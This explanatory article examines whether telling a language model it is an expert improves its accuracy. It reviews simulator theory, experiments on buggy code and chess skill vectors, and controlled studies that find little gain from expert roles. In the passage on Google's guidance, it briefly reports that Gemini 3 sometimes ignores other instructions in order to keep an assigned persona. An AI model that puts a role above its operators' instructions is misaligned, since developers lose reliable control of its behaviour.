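# Whether prompting a language model into an expert persona changes what it can do

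## What does it mean to give a language model a persona?

Persona prompting, or role prompting, means assigning a character to an AI language model before giving it a task. Usually a user or software developer puts a single sentence, such as "You are an expert in biology", before the question. People often do this hoping for more accurate answers, and researchers have run many experiments on whether it works, with conflicting results. A less practical question is whether a model that scores higher as an expert than without a role already had the ability, or whether the ability belongs in some sense to the character. Both questions depend on what a prompt can change in a language model.

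### From next-word prediction to an assistant

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. To produce a whole answer, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network's weights, which are numbers fixed by training, determine what probabilities it gives for a particular text.

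*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes how training worked for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The training data were hundreds of gigabytes of human writing, and training adjusted the model's weights to make the token that came next in the original text more probable. To continue a conversation between two theoretical physicists plausibly, a network needs some knowledge of what physicists talk about as well as grammar.

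A network at this stage is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with a second question, as on an exam sheet. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a way around this. The prompt is written as a dialogue between a User and an Assistant, with the request in the User's turn, and the network completes the Assistant's turn. Developers then apply post-training, which is further training on example dialogues and with rewards. This changes the network's weights and turns the base model into a chat model. Its default character is the Assistant, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, regards as distinct from the network that produces it.

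Chat models normally receive their input in a chat format, a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins. The input often starts with a system prompt, which *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 such prompts from 62 vendors, defines as the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before any user turn. Developers train chat models to give the system prompt priority over what users write, but the network receives the system prompt, the markers and the question as one continuous text. A persona is a character that this text assigns to the model, usually in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message.

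### What a persona changes

Write $\theta$ for the weights, $p$ for the persona, $q$ for the question and $a$ for the answer. The model then amounts to a probability distribution over answers, built up one token at a time:

$$P_\theta(a \mid p, q) = \prod_{t} P_\theta(a_t \mid p, q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The persona appears only to the right of the bar, next to the question, so changing it changes the input and leaves $\theta$ unchanged. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, distinguish three places where a developer can assign a role: the input, the weights (by further training) and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes while it processes a text. A persona prompt acts on the input. The activations then change because the network is processing a different text, and the answer may change too.

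The prompt "You are an expert in biology" gives a model no facts about biology, unlike a prompt that includes a chapter of a biology textbook. Any gain in accuracy from the persona therefore has to come from better use of what the model has already learned.

Suppose someone wants to ask a multiple-choice question, with options A to D, about which part of a cell produces most of its ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. Here are four ways to ask it.

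| Way of asking | Text that the network receives |
|---|---|
| Plain completion | The word "Question:", the question and its options, then the word "Answer:" |
| Chat, no persona | A marker that opens the user's turn, the question and its options, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Chat, expert persona | The same chat text with a system prompt in front: "You are an expert in biology." |
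| Chat, irrelevant persona | The same chat text with a different system prompt: "Your favorite color is green." |

The two persona wordings come from *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine chat models on 27 tasks. The paper treats the no-persona baseline as an "empty persona", $\varnothing$, so that every condition fits the same formula. The favourite colour is a control, since adding any sentence to the prompt may change scores for reasons unrelated to expertise. If a liking for green changes the score as much as a claim to know biology, there is no reason to credit the claimed expertise. "No persona" is a slightly misleading name, because a chat model without an assigned role still answers as the Assistant, and the experiment compares the expert with that default character.

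The table allows three different comparisons, and the literature does not always keep them apart:

- The same weights under two personas. The tester takes one chat model and compares the chat rows with each other. Only $p$ changes. This is the comparison that bears directly on role prompts.
- The same weights with and without the chat format. The tester takes one chat model and compares plain completion with chat. The question stays the same and the text around it changes.
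- A base model against its post-trained version. Here $\theta$ itself changes, from $\theta_{\text{base}}$ to $\theta_{\text{chat}}$.

The base-versus-chat comparison is the easiest to get wrong. Testers may give the base model plain text and the chat model its chat format, so that both the weights and the input differ. To isolate the effect of the weights, they would have to give both models identical text. Even then, the result would not show whether a role helps, because a chat model could beat its base version on a biology exam even if adding "You are an expert" made no difference to its score.

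### Scores and abilities

Most of the evidence on personas comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with an answer key, and many of these are multiple choice. There are two common ways to score them. In the first, the tester ends the prompt just before the answer, reads off the probabilities that the network gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable letter as the model's choice. In the second, the model writes a reply and a small program searches it for the chosen letter. Luz de Araujo and colleagues extracted answers from written replies in this way, with sampling set so that the model always produced its most probable next token. Either way, performance on a task $T$ of $N$ questions is the share of choices $\hat{a}_i$ that match the key $k_i$:

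$$M(p, T) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}_i = k_i\right]$$

The effect of a persona is then $M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T)$. With four options, blind guessing earns about 25%.

Both scoring methods can misrepresent a persona's effect. When the most probable letter counts as the model's answer, a persona that raises the correct letter's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 doesn't change the score, because that letter was already the top choice. A smaller rise, from 0.30 to 0.45, turns a wrong answer into a right one if the correct letter overtakes the previous top choice. When a program searches written replies for the answer, a persona that makes the model wordier can lead it to phrase a correct answer in a way the program fails to match.

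A score measures a model's performance under one particular prompt, sampling method and scoring rule, which can fall well short of its capability, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-3's translation from French into English using BLEU, which scores overlap with human reference translations. One of the smaller versions scored 15.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples and 36.4 when it contained 64. Reynolds and McDonell point out that a handful of sentence pairs cannot teach a language, so the vocabulary and grammar must already have been in the weights. When they looked at the failures without examples, they often found that the prompt had not made the task clear, and the model had continued with another French sentence or produced a row of underscores, like a blank for a student to fill in. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a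 model lacks an ability. Elicitation is the search for prompts, sampling methods or training that bring out an ability, and an expert persona is one of many candidates.

Reynolds and McDonell suspected that exam-style benchmarks understated GPT-3's abilities too. On some sections of one large multiple-choice test, it barely beat guessing. When a model must answer in its first token, it has only one pass through the network to work out the answer. A persona might therefore raise the score simply by leading the model to write out its working before answering.

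### How role prompts spread

The same 2021 paper contains an early role prompt and a control for it. Reynolds and McDonell gave GPT-3 a French phrase followed by the statement that a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates" it into English. On the larger of the two versions they tried, this scored 32.9, against 18.7 for their rerun of OpenAI's original prompt without examples. A bare layout, with the label "French:" before the phrase and "English:" after it, scored 33.3. On the smaller version, the translator prompt scored 26.5, the labels 23.5 and the original prompt 15.9. Most of the gain over OpenAI's prompt seems to have come from making it clear that an English sentence had to follow, which both the translator prompt and the labels do. Without the labels for comparison, the persona would have appeared to matter more than it probably did.

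They tried characters because a base model's output reflects the ways any person might continue a text, so naming a writer narrows the range of likely continuations. They also wrote an "Expert Generator", a short story in which a machine finds the person best qualified to answer a question. In their example, the question is how to make sure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, and the machine's screen shows the name Elon Musk, though the narrator had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist.

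Role prompts became popular along with ChatGPT. Luz de Araujo and colleagues trace their popularity to guides such as a widely read Reddit post from June 2023, which included the template "Act as a {role}". Academic work followed, and by October 2024 they could find 21 papers that used personas to try to improve task performance. The personas included doctors, software developers, and a coin, which was used for a problem about coin flips.

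The best count for deployed software comes from *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), which gathered 1,309 system prompts from company publications and popular online collections. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, citing this analysis, report that over 90% of the prompts contain role or identity instructions. However, 1,107 of the 1,309 belong to custom chatbots that people built on ChatGPT for a single purpose, where a role is the natural first line. The category also includes roles like "helpful assistant" and "customer service representative" along with claims to expertise, so the share of prompts that name an expert must be lower, and nobody seems to have counted it.

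### What the model makers advise

The companies that build the models have also promoted roles, though their claims have become more modest. In an earlier guide, Anthropic called role prompting the most powerful use of a system prompt and promised "enhanced accuracy" in work such as legal analysis. In the guide's example, a model with no role reviews a software contract and describes the terms as fairly standard. When assigned the role of general counsel at a large technology company, it advises against signing. However, the second prompt also includes the fact that the software will run the company's core data infrastructure, and it requests a professional opinion. The example cannot show what the role contributed, because the prompts differ in several ways and there is only one reply to each.

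Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. It still recommends giving the model a role but omits the earlier promise about the role's effects. According to the guide, a role in the system prompt "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", and the sample role is a plain "helpful coding assistant specializing in Python".

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction, though less consistently. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance* reports that the company advised users in an early guide to give the chatbot a role beginning "You are an expert". As The Decoder describes it, OpenAI's newer guide for ChatGPT users has four optional building blocks (goal, context, output format and boundaries), and a role is not one of them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, written for developers, offers starter prompts about writing style,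 finishing tasks and coding conventions, but none with an expert character. Yet OpenAI's general developer guide still recommends defining a role for coding agents, and one of its samples opens by calling the model a "world class web developer".

Google's developer documentation lists the persona as an optional part of a prompt and connects it with style and tone. On the same page, Google warns that flattery and artificial pressure, which helped some first-generation models, no longer improve results and often make them worse. For Gemini 3, Google also cautions that the model will sometimes ignore other instructions to keep to an assigned persona. In its advice to ordinary users, Google still connects personas with expertise. Its *Prompting best practices* defines a persona as "the expertise you want AI to draw from" and suggests a "seasoned advertising writer". Google gives no accuracy figures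 to support that definition, and the other makers give none where they recommend a role.

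## Why would a persona be expected to change what a model can do?

"You are an expert" adds no facts, so any explanation of why it might help has to account for how the same weights could give better or worse answers to the same question. The best-known explanation is the simulator theory. A base model learns from text written by people of very different ability, and to predict that text well it has to adjust to whoever seems to be writing. The next sentence is probably correct after two paragraphs of careful physics, but probably wrong after two paragraphs of confident nonsense, when a good predictor should give a high probability to more nonsense. On this view, a persona is evidence about the author, and it can change the quality of an answer by changing whose answer the model predicts.

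### Guessing who is writing

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claims that a model predicting the next word can represent some of the beliefs and goals of the text's author, and that this representation affects what the model writes. The claim covers only some contexts.

To show how this could happen, Andreas invented an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A third of them believe one set of statements (A), a third believe a different set (B), and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and then used it to generate new ones. Of the new articles, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believes everything. A simple classifier identified the type of author 98% of the time from the network's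 activations at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time, so a network trained on contradictory articles can still write like an author with consistent beliefs.

The pseudonymous writer Janus proposed a broader version in the September 2022 essay *Simulators*. Janus compared GPT to the laws of physics, which determine how any situation develops. In this picture, the network is the simulator, and it simulates the characters who appear in its text. Earlier writers on AI had imagined an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions, and Janus argued that GPT is none of these.

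Alexander also repeats a story from Janus about a user who asked GPT a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. Alexander thinks the model was only continuing a text about the question the first time, while the second prompt called for a text in which a clever AI answers it. The story is weak evidence because it involves one user and one question, and nobody counted how often each wording worked. The model picks tokens partly at random, so the original wording might also have done better on a second try. Domenic Denicola, a blogger who explains ChatGPT in the same way, says the default assistant can fail a basic word problem that the model solves when a user asks it to simulate a college algebra teacher.

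The theory also applies to post-training, in which human raters rewarded ChatGPT for being something like helpful, harmless and honest. As Alexander sees it, the network remained a simulator rather than becoming an oracle, but it now nearly always simulates the same character (Anthropic's persona selection model is a later development of this idea). An expert persona can therefore help only if the expert does better than this default character.

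### A prediction with invented numbers

The theory becomes easier to test as a formula. Let $w$ stand for a possible writer, and keep $p$ for the persona and $q$ for the question. If the network in effect averages over the writers who might be responsible for the text, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid p, q) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid p, q)\; P(\text{correct} \mid w, q)$$

The persona affects the first factor, the weight on each writer. By Bayes' rule, $P(w \mid p, q)$ is proportional to $P(p, q \mid w)\,P(w)$, so a persona sentence raises the weight on experts only if it precedes a larger share of experts' text than of other people's text.

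Suppose there are only two kinds of writer, experts who answer correctly 90% of the time and laypeople who answer correctly 40% of the time. If the weight on the expert is $e$, expected accuracy is $0.9e + 0.4(1-e)$, or $0.4 + 0.5e$. All the numbers in this example, including the weights in the table, are invented.

| Model and prompt | Weight on the expert | Expected accuracy | Change from no cue |
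|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no cue | 0.30 | 55% | |
| Base model, expert cue | 0.90 | 85% | +30 points |
| Chat model, no persona | 0.95 | 87.5% | |
| Chat model, expert persona | 0.98 | 89% | +1.5 points |
| Chat model, layperson persona | 0.10 | 45% | −42.5 points |

The theory thus predicts large effects in base models, and small gains but large losses in chat models. Finding no benefit from an expert role in a chat model would be only weak evidence against the theory, because a gain of a point or two is hard to detect. A chat model that still scored 87% while playing someone who knows very little would be much stronger evidence against it, so low-knowledge personas are a better test.

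Some of the assumptions behind the table are doubtful. The weight of 0.9 depends on the network treating the cue as good evidence, but many people who claim to be experts online get things wrong. A page of competent work is probably better evidence of competence than a claim to it. The 90% also has to be the network's own success rate when it imitates an expert, which may be far below a real expert's. Andreas points out that planning usually relies on open-ended search, which a network with a fixed number of layers cannot in general reproduce, so naming a grandmaster doesn't give the network a grandmaster's ability to calculate.

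### Bad code after bad code

Programming offers a cleaner test of whether a model matches the quality of the text before it, because a computer can check each answer by running it. Chen and colleagues (2021) described Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 problems from HumanEval, their set of short programming tasks. The bugs were common ones, such as counting one step too few or mistyping a character, and the code often ran without an error message but gave the wrong result.

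They then gave Codex 158 new problems, each preceded by three solved ones. The solutions were correct in one condition and contained the bugs in another. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the gap was wider for larger models. The new problems and each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the surrounding text.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which bigger models do worse, notes that larger models produced more correct code than smaller ones even after buggy examples. But buggy examples, compared with clean ones, reduced the larger models' performance more. In the training data, buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a better predictor should reproduce this pattern more faithfully. *Inverse Scaling* classifies the result as unwanted imitation.

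Alternatively, the buggy examples may have impaired Codex's performance because they were unlike its training data. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, since GitHub contains a lot of poor code and they had chosen bugs that are common there. Their reasoning is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve a model with one sentence about expertise, because three samples of earlier code had more influence than a direct request. However, Codex had learned to continue code rather than follow instructions, so a chat model might respond better.

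A later experiment shows that bad code can lower scores without imitation of a bad programmer. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the bug inside the unfinished program that the model had to complete. On problems adapted from HumanEval, four models solved between 41.1% and 54.9% at the first attempt when the partial program was sound, and between 0.5% and 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. The models often produced the same completions with the bug as without it. If they had been imitating a careless programmer, their completions should have changed. The bug also made the task harder, because a correct completion had to work around it. In the Codex experiment the new problem stayed the same, which makes it much better evidence for the simulator theory.

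### A chess network with a skill setting

In chess, ratings measure the skill of the players a model imitates. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect about three-quarters of the available score. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small networks on the records of 16 million human games from the chess site Lichess. The networks learned only to predict the next character in a record and were not given the rules. The larger one, with 16 layers, won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which is rated roughly 1300 Elo.

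Karvonen then tested whether the networks represented the players' skill, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. A probe on the 16-layer network distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. The game records listed moves but no ratings, so the network had to estimate skill from the moves.

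To test whether the estimate affected the network's own moves, Karvonen averaged its activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The difference between the two averages is a "skill vector", which Karvonen added to or subtracted from the activations while the network played Stockfish. Some games began from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. The win rates below come from 5,000 games per condition and count a draw as half a win.

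| Network and start of game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

From a normal start, the skill vector produces a small gain in one direction and a collapse in the other, as with the invented chat model. The gain is much larger when games begin with random moves. Twenty random moves look like very weak play, and the probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low skill. Karvonen suggests that the network was continuing these games as a weak player would, and that the skill vector restored much of the ability it already had.

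This is the closest match to the theory in any of these experiments, but it has two limits. First, the small gain from a normal start may have a different cause from the one in the invented example. The average game in the training data was at 1,690 Elo, which Karvonen thinks was already above the network's ability. Shifting the network towards stronger players cannot help much if it is unable to play like them. A small gain from an expert persona could likewise mean either that the model already answers as an expert or that it cannot do any better. Second, Karvonen changed the activations directly, with a strength chosen by trying several values. The network evidently has something like a skill setting, but the experiment does not show whether a prompt could change such a setting in a large language model.

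### Playing better than the teachers

A network can sometimes do better than the best of the people who produced its training data, so it does not always continue at their level. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained several networks on Lichess games, each time leaving out every player above a certain rating, and measured the networks' strength over 300 games against Stockfish. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but the one trained on players up to 1500 did not outperform the best of them.

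The networks surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures. Temperature controls how strongly a program favours likely tokens. At 1 the program follows the network's probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable token. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature is necessary in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to have made a given move, so the mixture above has equal weights. A network that copies this mixture exactly gets the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best player's result.

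Low temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder, but different players blunder in different ways, so the best move in a position can still be the most popular one. The network trained on players rated up to 1000 picked Stockfish's preferred move 22.6% of the time at temperature 1 and 29.6% of the time near 0. The vote helps less when the players are more alike. In common positions, stronger players' moves varied less, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why the 1500 network failed.

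This complicates the prediction about personas, because many testers also take the most probable answer. A persona then matters only if it changes which answer is most probable. In the invented base model with no cue, the correct option has 55%. If the errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, each has 15%, so an expert cue would not improve the top answer. But suppose 80% of laypeople share one misconception and the other 20% are right, while experts are right 90% of the time and otherwise make the same mistake. Without a cue, the wrong answer is now more probable, at 59% to 41%. Raising the weight on the expert to 0.9 gives the right answer 83%. When testers score the top answer, then, an expert cue should help mainly on questions that many people get wrong in the same way.

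Lin, Hilton and Evans built the TruthfulQA benchmark from questions whose most frequent answer on the internet is false, such as questions about urban legends. Andreas uses their results as a case study. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of answers were truthful, and large models were wrong more often than small ones. When the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought carefully, the figure rose to 58%. When the prompt was full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, it dropped below 20%. Neither of these two prompts contained information about the test questions.

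The theory predicts both the gain and the loss for a model without a strong default character. The professor may account for only part of the gain, though. The helpful prompt also described the author's wish to give true answers and included examples of truthful ones, and either could have had the same effect without the professor. The benchmark is also an unusually favourable case. Avoiding a popular myth requires a model to prefer one familiar answer over another, whereas a hard chemistry question may require knowledge or reasoning that the model lacks whatever persona it is given. Even with the professor, 42% of the answers were not truthful.

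### A grandmaster prompt that was not enough

Slatton (2023) reported that a newly released OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played chess at about 1800 Elo. This was a surprise because in Slatton's earlier attempts GPT-4, a chat model, had lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, even with long instructions, descriptions of the board and written reasoning. Mathieu Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* put the instruct model at around 1750 Elo, with illegal moves in 16% of games, and found two chat models much more brittle. Acher concluded that training for chat makes GPT worse at chess.

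According to the simulator theory, a model may play chess better when it continues a record of good moves than when a user asks it for a move in chat. It predicts that a good move will follow the record, but in chat it predicts what a helpful assistant would reply, and that assistant may not be good at chess. If so, telling the assistant that it is a strong player should help.

That did not happen in a test by the blogger Dynomight. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), Dynomight told every model to be a chess grandmaster, and the instruct model still did far better than the others. The grandmaster line may have helped a little, but no model played without it, so there is no way to tell from this test. Carlini, a computer scientist who tested the instruct model in 2023, tried a cue better suited to a text predictor by starting the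 game record with the names of star players and high ratings, as records of top games do. Carlini thought this made little difference but did not compare it with an ordinary header.

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is not a base model, so this is not a comparison between a base model and a chat model. Hackaday notes that OpenAI groups it with InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback to follow instructions. The two models also differ in their weights and possibly in how much chess they learned from, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of chat training.

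Dynomight's follow-up is more informative because it kept the weights fixed. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that different prompts brought GPT-4o, a chat model, close to the instruct model's level. Dynomight gave it three worked examples and had it repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one. GPT-4o could evidently play much better chess than its usual replies suggested. This supports the idea that the text around a question affects how well a model answers it. But the prompts that worked relied on examples and repeated moves, and telling the other models they were grandmasters had not been enough on its own to make them play well.

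### Does the theory add anything to next-token prediction?

Some readers of *Simulators* objected that calling a language model a simulator explains nothing, because everything the theory accounts for already follows from next-token prediction and the training data. Almost any program that updates a state step by step could count as a simulator. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, works through possible games move by move, but calling it a simulator adds nothing to our understanding of how it plays.

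Defenders of the theory agree that it is no more accurate than next-token prediction, but they value it as a shortcut. Nobody can work out by hand what billions of weights will do with a given prompt, so knowing that a model predicts the next token doesn't help a user guess whether naming an expert will matter. Thinking of the model as predicting what a particular author would write next at least suggests an answer, though it may be wrong. They also think AlphaZero is a useful contrast. It was trained to win, so showing it the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen would not make it continue like Carlsen. A network trained to imitate human games should be sensitive to who is playing, and Karvonen's networks were. Chat models are first trained to imitate and later rewarded for correct answers, which favors answering well under any persona.

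A more serious criticism is that people can imitate others without thinking as they do. An actor who plays a scientist may prepare by reading about the period, and a novelist usually knows the right answer before giving a foolish character the wrong one. A network could similarly use the same process to find an answer for every character, then adapt the answer to the role. Defenders reply that the theory describes only the text a network produces, not how the network produces it.

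A persona's effect on accuracy depends on how the network produces the answer. If the network finds the answer first and then phrases it in character, an expert persona should change a reply's style far more than its correctness, though a foolish persona could still lower accuracy because the role calls for mistakes. If the persona changes how the network looks for the answer, an expert persona could also help it solve problems that the default character gets wrong. Both accounts predict little or no gain in a chat model whose default character is already close to expert level. They differ more clearly for base models, where only the second predicts a large improvement.

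## Do expert personas make answers more accurate?

In chat models, a plain expert role usually makes no reliable difference to accuracy. The two broadest controlled studies both found this, although one also found gains from roles written to fit each question. The simulator theory and the view that a role mainly affects style both predict this result, so it does not support one over the other.

### 162 roles and no gain

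*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions. The models came from four families (Flan-T5, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), with up to 72 billion parameters. The roles included physicist and surgeon, but also blacksmith, cousin and "Medical Diagnostic AI". Each role appeared in four wordings, such as "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a lawyer", with and without "Imagine" at the start. For all the models except Flan-T5, the role went into the system prompt. The control had the same user message and no system prompt, so only the persona differed.

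Adding a persona did not raise accuracy above the control. However, most of the 162 roles have no special knowledge of most questions, so averaging over all of them does not test expert prompts. A better test compares roles that match a question's subject with roles that don't. Zheng and colleagues estimated that a match raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or about ten more correct answers on 2,410 questions.

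The design could have missed some benefits. The prompt told the chat models to reply with only the option number, so a persona couldn't help by leading the model to write out its working. Small gains are also hard to detect. A score of 70% on 2,410 questions has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, although comparing two prompts on the same questions is more precise.

The roles did have some effect on the models. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) also used 162 personas and compared them with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation in the results than the paraphrases did, in all seven models and on all five datasets. If the models were merely sensitive to wording, the variation should have been about the same. Zheng and colleagues also saw differences between roles, but concluded that the effect of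 any one persona may be largely random.

### Choosing the best persona afterwards

Zheng and colleagues also report a result that looks more encouraging. If one takes, for each question, whichever persona did best on it, accuracy rises significantly. Write $\hat{a}_i(p)$ for the model's choice on question $i$ under persona $p$, and $k_i$ for the correct answer as before. The score is then

$$M_{\text{best}}(T) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{p}\, \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}_i(p) = k_i\right]$$

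A question counts as correct here if at least one of the 162 personas got it right. A user would already need the correct answer to know which persona that was, so choosing personas this way wouldn't help them in practice.

Random variation alone can produce such a rise. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and 20% wrong under every persona, and each persona has an independent 50% chance of being right on each remaining question. Every persona then scores about 70%. With five personas, the best-per-question score is about 79%, because all five fail on one of those remaining questions only once in 32 times. But no method of choosing the persona in advance can be expected to score more than 70%, since which persona gets each of those questions right is random.

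The gain would be available if some personas were predictably better at some questions, and Zheng and colleagues looked for such a pattern. In the first version of their study, they picked the role most similar to the question, trained one classifier to identify the question's subject and another to predict the best role, and asked a model to choose its own role. In the final version, automatic selection often did no better than choosing a role at random. Identifying the subject was not the main difficulty, since the subject classifier in the first version was right 78.1% of the time.

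It may be possible to get some of the gain without predicting which persona will work. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), Kim and colleagues improved reasoning accuracy by generating one answer with a persona and one without, then selecting between them. This still requires a way to judge the finished answers.

### An earlier version found the opposite

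The November 2023 version of the same study, titled *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?* (Zheng, Pei and Jurgens, 2023), reported that adding a role improved performance by at least 20% compared with the control. Interpersonal roles such as "friend" helped most consistently. Zheng and colleagues then changed several parts of the experiment, and in October 2024 they replaced this version with the one that found no gain.

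| | November 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Flan-T5-XXL, Llama-2-7B-chat, OPT-IML (1.3B) | Flan-T5-XXL, Mistral-7B, Llama 3 (8B, 70B), Qwen2.5 (7B, 72B) |
| Questions | 2,457 | 2,410 |
| Position of the role | Within the instruction or before the question | System prompt, except for Flan-T5 |
| Wordings | Six, including "You are talking to your mom" | Four, without "your" |
| Reported effect | Roles help | No gain |

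The newer models are much stronger, which may have reduced the effect, but differences between the prompts are another possible cause. In 2023, the persona prompt for Llama 2 and OPT referred to "a role-playing context followed by a multiple-choice question", while the control mentioned only the question, so the two conditions differed in more than the role. For Flan-T5, the printed persona template has a slot for the answer options, but the control template does not. This may be a slip in the table. If the control did lack the options, the model had to choose an answer number without being given the answers the numbers stood for, and almost any persona would have appeared to help. In the 2024 templates, the question text is the same in both conditions. Because the models and the prompts changed together, we cannot tell from the two versions which change removed the gain.

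Even the first version gave little evidence that claimed expertise helps. Pei told The Markup (2024) that the team had expected the engineer role to answer engineering questions better than other roles, but it didn't. Jurgens said there "wasn't any benefit to choosing a role from the topical domain of the question".

### Three ways to measure a persona's effect

Luz de Araujo and colleagues set three requirements for personas and measured how well models met each one. An expert role should not make answers worse, an irrelevant detail should have no effect, and a relevant detail such as education should have an effect in the expected direction. They tested nine open-weight chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. The 21,575 questions covered factual knowledge, logic puzzles and mathematics, and many of the maths problems required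 the model to produce an answer instead of picking one from a list.

Expertise advantage, $\mathrm{Adv}_M(p, T)$, is the persona effect defined earlier, $M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T)$, for an expert persona $p$. It should be zero or higher. Robustness uses the same difference for a set $\mathcal{I}_T$ of personas that are irrelevant to the task, and takes the worst one:

$$\mathrm{Rob}_M(\mathcal{I}_T, T) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{I}_T} \mathrm{Adv}_M(p, T)$$

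This should be zero. The irrelevant personas were twelve names and six favourite colours, each treated as a separate set.

Fidelity compares the order in which personas should score with the order in which they do score, using a rank correlation called Kendall's $\tau$. Without ties, for $n$ personas it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the expected order and $D$ the number in the reverse order. A value of 1 means that the whole order is as expected, and −1 means that it is completely reversed. Suppose an expert in the wrong field scores 70%, an expert in a related field 72% and an expert in the right field 71%. Two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so $\tau$ is 1/3. The measure ignores the size of the differences. Scores of 70.0%, 70.1% and 70.2% would give a perfect 1, even though no user would notice the improvement.

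### Small gains from closely matched experts

Expert roles helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the 27 tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. That is weak evidence that the roles help, because a sentence with no effect would also score close to 100%. Clear improvements were less common. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks with moderately specialised expert roles. With highly specialised ones, Gemma-2-27B got significantly worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

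Luz de Araujo and colleagues wrote a fixed role for each task, such as "You are an expert in biology" for every biology question. They also had Gemma-2-27B read each question and write three roles for it, from broad to narrow. For a question about a moving cart, these might be an expert in physics, in classical mechanics and in elastic collisions. Across all models and tasks, the fixed roles and the broad ones had a positive effect too small to distinguish from chance. The two narrower roles produced significant gains, and roles written for the question worked better in larger models.

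This is the best evidence in either study that an expert role can improve accuracy, but the improvement may not come from playing an expert. "You are an expert in elastic collisions" also identifies the type of problem. A much larger model has already read and classified the question before a 2-billion-parameter model receives this role.

An expert role can contain hints about how to answer, as one of the tasks shows. Each question comes with a passage that contradicts the real-world answer, and the model is supposed to follow the passage. One of the example roles given to Gemma-2-27B as a guide was an expert in applying information from texts "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is practically an instruction for solving the task. Expert roles helped or did no harm on this task in every model, but they did not improve physics and engineering scores and sometimes lowered them.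 The experiment did not separate the hint from the role by testing a prompt that gave only the hint, such as "This question is about elastic collisions".

Further regressions estimated that accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points with each additional level of education, 0.2 points with each step closer to the question's subject and 0.8 points with each step of specialisation. Changing the persona from an expert in an unrelated field to an expert in the right one takes two steps, so it adds about 0.4 points, the same as Zheng and colleagues' estimate for matching a role to the subject. A model prompted as an expert in law should therefore do almost as well at physics as one prompted as an expert in physics.

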